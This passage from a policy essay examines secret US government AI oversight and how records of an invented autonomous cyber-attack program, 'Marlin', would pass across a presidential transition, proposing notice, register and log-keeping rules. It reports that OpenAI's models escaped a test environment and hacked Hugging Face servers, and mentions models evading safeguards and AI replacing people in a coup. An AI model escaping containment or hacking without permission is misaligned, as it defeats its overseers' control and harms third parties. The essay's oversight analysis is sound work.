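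Officials have said much less about why the framework itself should be secret, and the White House did not answer Semafor's question about it. Cairncross has defended the general approach. In an October 1 talk, he warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Companies may speak more openly about a model's weaknesses if they trust the government to keep the information private.

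That does not explain why officials could show the rules to Meta and Nvidia but not publish them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors free markets, worried about the burden on business and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The government could publish the procedures and the criteria for choosing partners while keeping the tests and the names secret.

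Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy hampers safety research. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts of the attack on August 26. Outside researchers cannot tell whether the government now tests for such behavior. The order requires only an assessment of what a model can do in a cyberattack, which does not measure whether the model would hack without permission.

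In September Trump also asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

### What a new government would find

The index, the order and the press reports make it possible to work out roughly where the records are.

| Record | Who should have it | What is public |
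|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, scores and the threshold | The NSA and the agencies it works with | Only that the order required them |
| The voluntary framework | Office of the National Cyber Director and companies taking part | Title, date, length and leaked details |
| Messages naming trusted partners | Federal agencies and the AI companies that received them | Number, dates and length |
| Draft order discussing legal authority | Office of the National Cyber Director | Date and length |
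| Evaluations finished after June 2026 | The Commerce Department's testing center | Nothing |
| The models, their training data and the developers' own tests | The companies | Whatever each company publishes |

Most of the government's share of the records should survive a change of president. The Office of the National Cyber Director answers Freedom of Information Act requests, which suggests that its files are agency records and would stay when the president leaves. Kratsios's papers are harder to categorize because he runs an agency but also advises the president personally. Papers from his advisory work would probably count as presidential records and go to the National Archives.

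A new NSA director could read every score but might have trouble interpreting them. The order tells agencies to "maintain" the tests as well as develop them, so the questions and the threshold will probably change as models improve. A record that a model fell below the threshold in September 2026 would mean little unless the agency had also kept that month's version of the tests.

Repeating a test could be harder still. The government's early access lasts up to 30 days, and the order does not require a developer to preserve the version the government examined. Companies often update and retire models. If a new administration doubted an old result, it might have to ask the developer for that version, which the developer might no longer have.

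## What the next government would inherit, and proposals to change it

A new administration would have trouble repeating an old test of a commercial model, and more trouble if the model were inside a waived special access program, which the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reports to Congress. The program in the example below is invented, but the legal duties exist today.

In June 2027 the secretary of defense starts a waived program called Marlin. A contractor trains a frontier model on classified data and runs it for Cyber Command, which conducts the military's computer attacks. At first the model only finds weaknesses in foreign military networks. In late March 2028 the contractor replaces it with a version that can plan and carry out a whole attack. The president's party loses the White House that November. On December 11 the outgoing secretary authorizes Marlin to attack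 without a person approving each step. The first target, in February 2029, is a military network that also serves a civilian port.

| Date | Event | Notice the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Officials prepare to start Marlin | Notice to the defense committees, then a 30-day wait |
| February and March 2028 | Old deadlines for annual reports pass | None since the end of 2021 |
| Late March 2028 | A more capable model replaces the first | None for the change itself |
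| November 7, 2028 | Presidential election | A classified summary of major operations for the president-elect |
| December 11, 2028 | The secretary authorizes attacks | None to Congress until an attack takes place |
| January 3, 2029 | The new Congress meets | None |
| January 20, 2029 | The new president takes office | A briefing for the national security adviser, on request |
| February 2029 | First attack | Notice to the defense committees within 48 hours, if the attack counts as sensitive |

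### Who would know in January 2029

The president-elect might learn of Marlin from the classified summary. But until December Marlin is a tool rather than an operation, so outgoing officials could reasonably leave it out. The planned attack probably belongs in the summary, but officials may have delivered the summary in November, before the secretary authorized the attack. After January 20 the president could demand answers, but would first have to know the program exists.

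The new secretary of defense is better placed, and can ask on the first day for the Pentagon's account of its special access programs. If nobody suggests asking, the secretary will learn of Marlin through the yearly review that the classification order requires. But if the Pentagon reviews Marlin each June, the review will come four months after the first attack.

At most twelve senior members of Congress are entitled to details of waived programs, and probably only they would know about Marlin. Some of them will have retired or lost their seats by January 2029. But the committees keep their right of access, so a single returning member who remembers Marlin could ask to review the program again.

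The intelligence committees have long experience with computer espionage but may never have heard of Marlin. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) praised one-time briefings on selected military space programs and criticized "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs "that impede oversight".

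The defense committees receive a quarterly briefing on military cyber operations, but Malik and colleagues point out that it need not reveal the decision to authorize any one system. They contrast this with missions to kill or capture particular people, for which Congress requires notice within 48 hours. They overlook section 395 of title 10, which sets the same limit for sensitive military cyber operations. But that notice comes after the operation, so Congress would learn of the attack on the port's network only after it was over.

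The Pentagon's inspector general may examine Marlin, but nobody has to tell the office that it exists.

Everything else depends on the goodwill of officials who already know about the program. Before leaving, an outgoing secretary can arrange for the successor to be read in, and Marlin's manager can ask for a meeting in the first week. But both have a reason to wait if they expect the new administration to cancel the program.

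### Why AI is harder to hand over than a weapon

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes two obstacles to oversight. Secrecy hides a government AI system from outsiders, and even officials with access may be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

Marlin also changed faster than any yearly report could show. If the old March 1 report were still required, the 2028 edition would have gone out just before the contractor replaced the model, and the next one just after the first attack. Engineers need years to extend a missile's range, and the work shows up in the budget, but a new version of a model may arrive under the same contract at little extra cost.

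The contractor may hold much of the evidence, and the Pentagon can change contractors quickly. In September 2026 it was about to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). An official checking those models' answers to commanders later would need the logs and the version of the model used at the time. The Pentagon may have kept the logs, but it has little power to make a former supplier provide the model.

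It would be hard to confirm that a canceled Marlin was gone. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fit on a few storage drives, whereas a secret bomber needs a hangar, a crew and spare parts. An official or the contractor could keep a copy, or another office could run the model under a new name, much as the Air Force continued Timber Wind's work without admitting the connection. Running many copies at once, however, takes a lot of specialized computing equipment, which inspectors could look for.

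Marlin might also have very few witnesses. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that people seizing power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. The same reasoning applies to a bad handover, though that is a much smaller danger than a coup. The Bay of Pigs landing took hundreds of CIA staff. If Marlin needs 30 people, far fewer can answer a new president's questions, take a concern to the inspector general, or threaten to resign, as the lawyers who forced changes to Stellar Wind did in 2004.

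The people still able to check Marlin would need unusual skills. Senator Rockefeller could not evaluate Stellar Wind without a lawyer and a technician. A legislator reviewing Marlin would need someone who could judge whether its tests resembled real attacks and whether the model behaved the same way outside testing.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has started to require some of the missing records, mainly from intelligence agencies. The intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, part of the defense act of December 2025, requires each agency head to track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, both intelligence committees think this should include documenting where training data came from when agencies can readily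 find out, continuing to test systems in real-world conditions, and setting conditions for retraining or retiring them.

A new agency head could learn a lot from such a file. But the list is the committees' view of what tracking should involve, and the statement does not ask agencies to send the committees the results. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), an earlier version of the act, also had a section on harmonizing agencies' policies for training models on classified data, the kind of training Marlin's contractor does.

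Section 705 of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the director of national intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report every 180 days on each "novel use" of AI that an agency was considering for the coming year. The report would describe the purpose, the risks, the tests done and still needed, and any expected increase in cost. The requirement would expire in October 2032.

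If section 705 became law in December 2026, one of these reports would be due around March 2029, in time to help new committee members. But the reports cover planned uses, so a use could appear in one report and drop out of the next once the agency adopted it. A use also counts as novel only if it is missing from the agency's AI inventory, breaks a restriction in that inventory, or is "high-impact" under executive branch policy. The public text of President Trump's NSPM-11 has no high-impact category, so that last test may cover little until the administration defines one. Section 705 would not apply to Marlin because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency.

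Section 703, which deals with AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as give advice), might cover Marlin indirectly. The director would have to consider a rule for departments that use an intelligence agency's information in such a system. Under the rule, they would have to describe the system, its expected uses and any important changes to that agency. If the director adopted the rule and Marlin used NSA intelligence, the NSA would have a record of Marlin, including the new model of March 2028. The director would also have to consider rules for logging what agents do, but would not have to adopt either proposal.

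Other sections cover the use of AI to choose targets for lethal strikes. The director would have to review this use and report to the committees within 180 days. Agencies would label the intelligence with the model's name, the task it performed and a contact person, so a newcomer reading an old targeting file would know whom to ask.

Congress had not passed the 2027 legislation by December 8, 2026. The House Intelligence Committee approved its intelligence authorization bill on July 20 (Vance 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). By mid-October, the full House had passed a defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

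The final defense bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on December 8 and includes an intelligence authorization act. Negotiators may have changed or dropped the Senate committee's AI sections. According to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the two chambers also disagreed about procedure. The Senate wanted to combine the defense bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

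A separate bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require more information from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

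This would help with Marlin. The contractor would probably have had to disclose the new model by the summer of 2028, and the new secretary would inherit the disclosures in the Pentagon's files. But the companies would report to the Pentagon, so a committee would still have to know what to ask for.

### Notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose a notification rule that closely fits Marlin. A government would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee with security clearance after authorizing an AI system to begin offensive cyber operations without real-time human approval. The rule would apply when an operation might affect civilian infrastructure, and would exempt purely defensive systems.

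The notice would identify the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects. It would also confirm that officials had established who deployed and commanded the system, and had weighed the expected harm against the military purpose. It would not include the evidence itself. The committee would publish a redacted summary.

Because officials could fill a written notice with empty assurances, the committee could also question in closed session the technical staff who carried out the review. Malik and colleagues argue that witnesses would find it hard to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning, but they know of no direct test of this in secret oversight. The A-12 case lends the idea a little support, since the Navy's cost analyst admitted, when asked, that she had more than the official estimates.

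For Marlin the deadline would be December 14, 2028. The committee would hear about the attack two months before it happened, whereas under present law Congress would learn of it afterward. But the new Congress would convene only 20 days after the deadline. Returning members could inform the others if the whole committee had received the notice, but if only its leaders had, one or two retirements could leave no one on the committee who knew about it. The government could prevent this by resending all current notices each January to whoever then led the committee.

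The duty would also begin late. Neither the training in 2027 nor the new model in 2028 would trigger it, and a version of Marlin that only suggested targets to human operators never would. As first described, the duty depends on the government's own finding about who commands the system, so officials could avoid it by never making that finding. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and would close it by attaching the duty to the authorization itself.

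They also compared oversight bodies in six democracies to see which could receive such a notice.

| Country and body | Legal access to secrets | Obstacle to a notice about a current operation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is over |
| United States, intelligence committees | Yes | Military cyber operations follow separate rules |
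| India, Standing Committee on Defence | No | It has no right to secret briefings |
| Germany, Parliamentary Control Panel | The government must inform it but can refuse | It oversees intelligence services, not the military's cyber forces |
| France, Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | The law excludes current operations and the instructions behind them |
| Australia, Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |

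Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for intelligence operations. In several countries, the law that lets legislators see secrets also keeps them from examining particular operations. In this reading, governments agreed to share secrets because legislators gave up scrutiny of those operations.

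The researchers based the table on their own reading of the statutes. To check it, they had three separate instances of a language model classify the same laws. All three classified only the American committees as clearly able to receive a notice, but their other ratings exactly matched the researchers' in only 53 percent of cases, mostly because the models' ratings were stricter. The main conclusion is therefore better supported than the individual ratings, although a specialist in German or French law might still read those statutes differently.

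Canada has a more flexible rule. Its committee of parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons and can block the review only until the activity ends. Malik and colleagues propose also notifying the committee when an activity is authorized. In Marlin's case, the new committee would then have the December record from its first day, even if the secretary delayed a full review until the attack was over.

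### A register and a duty to brief

Most of the trouble in January 2029 comes from people not knowing that Marlin exists. Congress could require a single register of compartmented AI programs, kept by a career official with some protection against dismissal. Each entry would give the program's purpose, its manager and contractor, the date of the last major change to the model, and the names of the legislators briefed. Congress could also forbid spending on unregistered programs, to discourage managers from leaving them off. It already forbids intelligence agencies from spending money on a new compartment before giving notice.

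Such a list would be valuable to a foreign spy, and in the 1980s the Pentagon cited security as its reason for not keeping a complete one. The risk depends on how much the register contains. A code name, a date and a telephone number would reveal little about how Marlin works but would be enough for a new secretary to find it. The official could keep fuller entries on paper in a separate safe.

Protection against dismissal could also let an official nobody elected obstruct the government voters chose. The post should therefore carry no power to approve programs or decide who sees them. Its holder would have to show the whole register to the president and the secretary of defense on the day each took office. The courts may not accept strong protection, given the dispute over the members of the privacy board. For military programs at least, a second copy of the register could go to the head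 of the Government Accountability Office, whose term outlasts any president's.

The register helps only if officials read it, so the law would also need to require briefings. Congress could add compartmented AI programs to the summary that the president-elect receives. It could also require the Pentagon to brief each new secretary within a week and each new committee leader within 30 days, including those who arrive mid-term. The president-elect would then learn about Marlin before taking office. The secretary would learn about it in time to stop the February attack, but a new committee chair might not learn about it until just before the attack.

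Presidents have long claimed a constitutional power to control national security secrets. An outgoing president might use it to refuse to share secrets with a transition team, which does not yet govern and might leak them. That power passes to the new president at noon on January 20. From then on, a duty to brief the president supports the president's control, because without it the program's staff decide what the president knows. The duty to brief committee leaders is more open to challenge, though Congress already requires regular briefings on controlled access programs.

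Briefings can also mislead. The people planning the Cuban invasion briefed Kennedy on it several times. The Pentagon should have to leave the new secretary a paper listing what has changed since the last approval, who objected and when the next decision is due. Someone from outside the program should present the risks.

Former staff could help too. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence statement, the fiscal 2026 act ordered a study of whether people who left intelligence jobs in the past five years could keep access to classified information. The defense act ordered a similar review for Pentagon staff. If the Pentagon let former staff keep their access, a new secretary could more easily call in the manager who had started Marlin.

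### Renewal by the new president

Congress could go further and let each program's authority lapse unless the new president renewed it in writing within a set period, such as 90 days. Deeks has suggested a law, modeled on the rules for covert action findings, that would require the president to approve the riskiest national security uses of AI and notify Congress. Like a finding, the approval would remain in force after the president who signed it left office unless Congress added a deadline.

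Expiry has an advantage over a duty to brief. Marlin's staff would lose their program if they said nothing, so even those who feared cancellation would have a reason to tell the president about it.

A 90-day limit would run until April 20, 2029, two months after the first attack. The law would therefore also have to suspend any attacks made without human approval until the president decided. That pause could be dangerous in a crisis, so the president would need a way to lift it quickly for a particular operation.

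Renewal can also become routine. President Bush kept renewing Stellar Wind, and short funding periods did not control the cost of Chevaline. A president facing a hundred renewals in the first spring would probably sign most of them without reading them, so the requirement should cover only a short list of systems, such as those that can attack without approval for each step or monitor Americans in bulk. For Marlin, the president should see the objections as well as the case for renewal.

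### Keeping the model and its logs

Suppose the new secretary learns about Marlin in time and asks whether the tests justified the December authorization. To answer, reviewers would need the exact model the outgoing secretary approved, its instructions, the tests and their results, and the logs of what the model did. To see how much the March replacement had changed, they would also want the 2027 version, which the contractor may have deleted to save space.

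The contract could require the contractor to deposit a copy of each version with the government before that version went into use. A company might object, since the weights of a frontier model are among its most valuable secrets. The Pentagon could reduce this concern by training such models in data centers it owned, as it hopes to do with AI Arsenal. The test results might be stored in a "test and evaluation repository" at the Pentagon, which the defense bill before the House of Representatives has a section on.

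Preserving a program can conflict with canceling it, however. If the new president ended Marlin because it was too dangerous, someone could steal an archived copy or use it to restart the program. An office outside the program should hold the archive in encrypted form, and two agencies should have to agree before anyone opens it. The program would then have to delete its own copies, and the contractor would have to certify in writing that it had done the same. Inspectors could use the archive to repeat old tests but not to run operations.

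Logs are cheaper to keep and less dangerous if stolen, though they could still reveal targets. They might also be the best substitute for the missing witnesses. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence bill calls for a review of whether agencies can trace each action of an AI agent to the cleared person it acted for. The new secretary could use such a record to find the person to call. The CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes while it had sole control of them, so Marlin's own staff should not have access to the record.

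### Staff who can judge the evidence

Committees could hire their own specialists to read these records. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive branch. For Marlin, the law would have to guarantee access for a minimum number of committee staff, perhaps two for each party on each defense committee. Otherwise the secretary could brief twelve legislators and exclude the staff who could advise them.

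Each extra person with access might leak, which is the usual objection. A few specialists would have added little to that risk in a program as widely known inside the government as Stellar Wind. Marlin is smaller, so specialists would make up a larger share of those with access, but they would also be among the few people outside the program who understood it. Staff whose jobs do not depend on one committee chair would also carry knowledge from one Congress to the next.

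Getting committees to use what they have is harder. Malik and colleagues cite a 1984 argument by political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz that legislators prefer to wait for someone else to raise an alarm, because regular inspections take time and bring few rewards. Secrecy makes this worse, since few outsiders can raise an alarm and legislators cannot campaign on problems they find in closed sessions. Malik and colleagues hope that a dated notice would give committees a limited task instead of an endless search, but they leave open whether legislators would do even that.

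Expert overseers can still be uncritical. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was well staffed, but it mostly promoted the program it oversaw. One partial remedy is to give the minority party its own specialists and let those specialists question witnesses. A rule could also require members to record each year whether they had examined each program, so that a newcomer could see which ones nobody had examined.

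### Putting the rules into law

Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wants a statute, which would be harder to undo than the memorandum behind President Biden's AI inventory. In October 2026, Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress, similarly urged Congress to put safeguards for military AI into the 2027 defense act.

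There is also a diplomatic reason. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper notes that even a sincere promise may not convince them, because the officials who make decisions change, and so do their aims. A foreign government that knew about Marlin would have little reason to rely on limits that only the last president had accepted. A statute would be somewhat more convincing, although the most important limits might have to stay secret.

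Laws can also go unenforced. In 2024 Congress ordered the director of national intelligence and the secretary of defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence statement says that a year later they had not done so, and that the intelligence agencies had not responded to repeated questions from Congress. Congress can weaken its own rules too, as it did with the annual special access reports. It could discourage agencies from neglecting required reports by withholding part of a program's funding until the report arrives.

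The wording of such a law would matter as much as its permanence. If Congress copied Biden's framework unchanged, the Pentagon could still leave Marlin off the inventory because of the framework's gaps. The law would have to cover compartmented programs explicitly and require a new entry whenever a model gained the ability to act without human approval. Congress could also set a February 1 deadline for the inventory, so that a new secretary of defense would receive it within two weeks of the inauguration.
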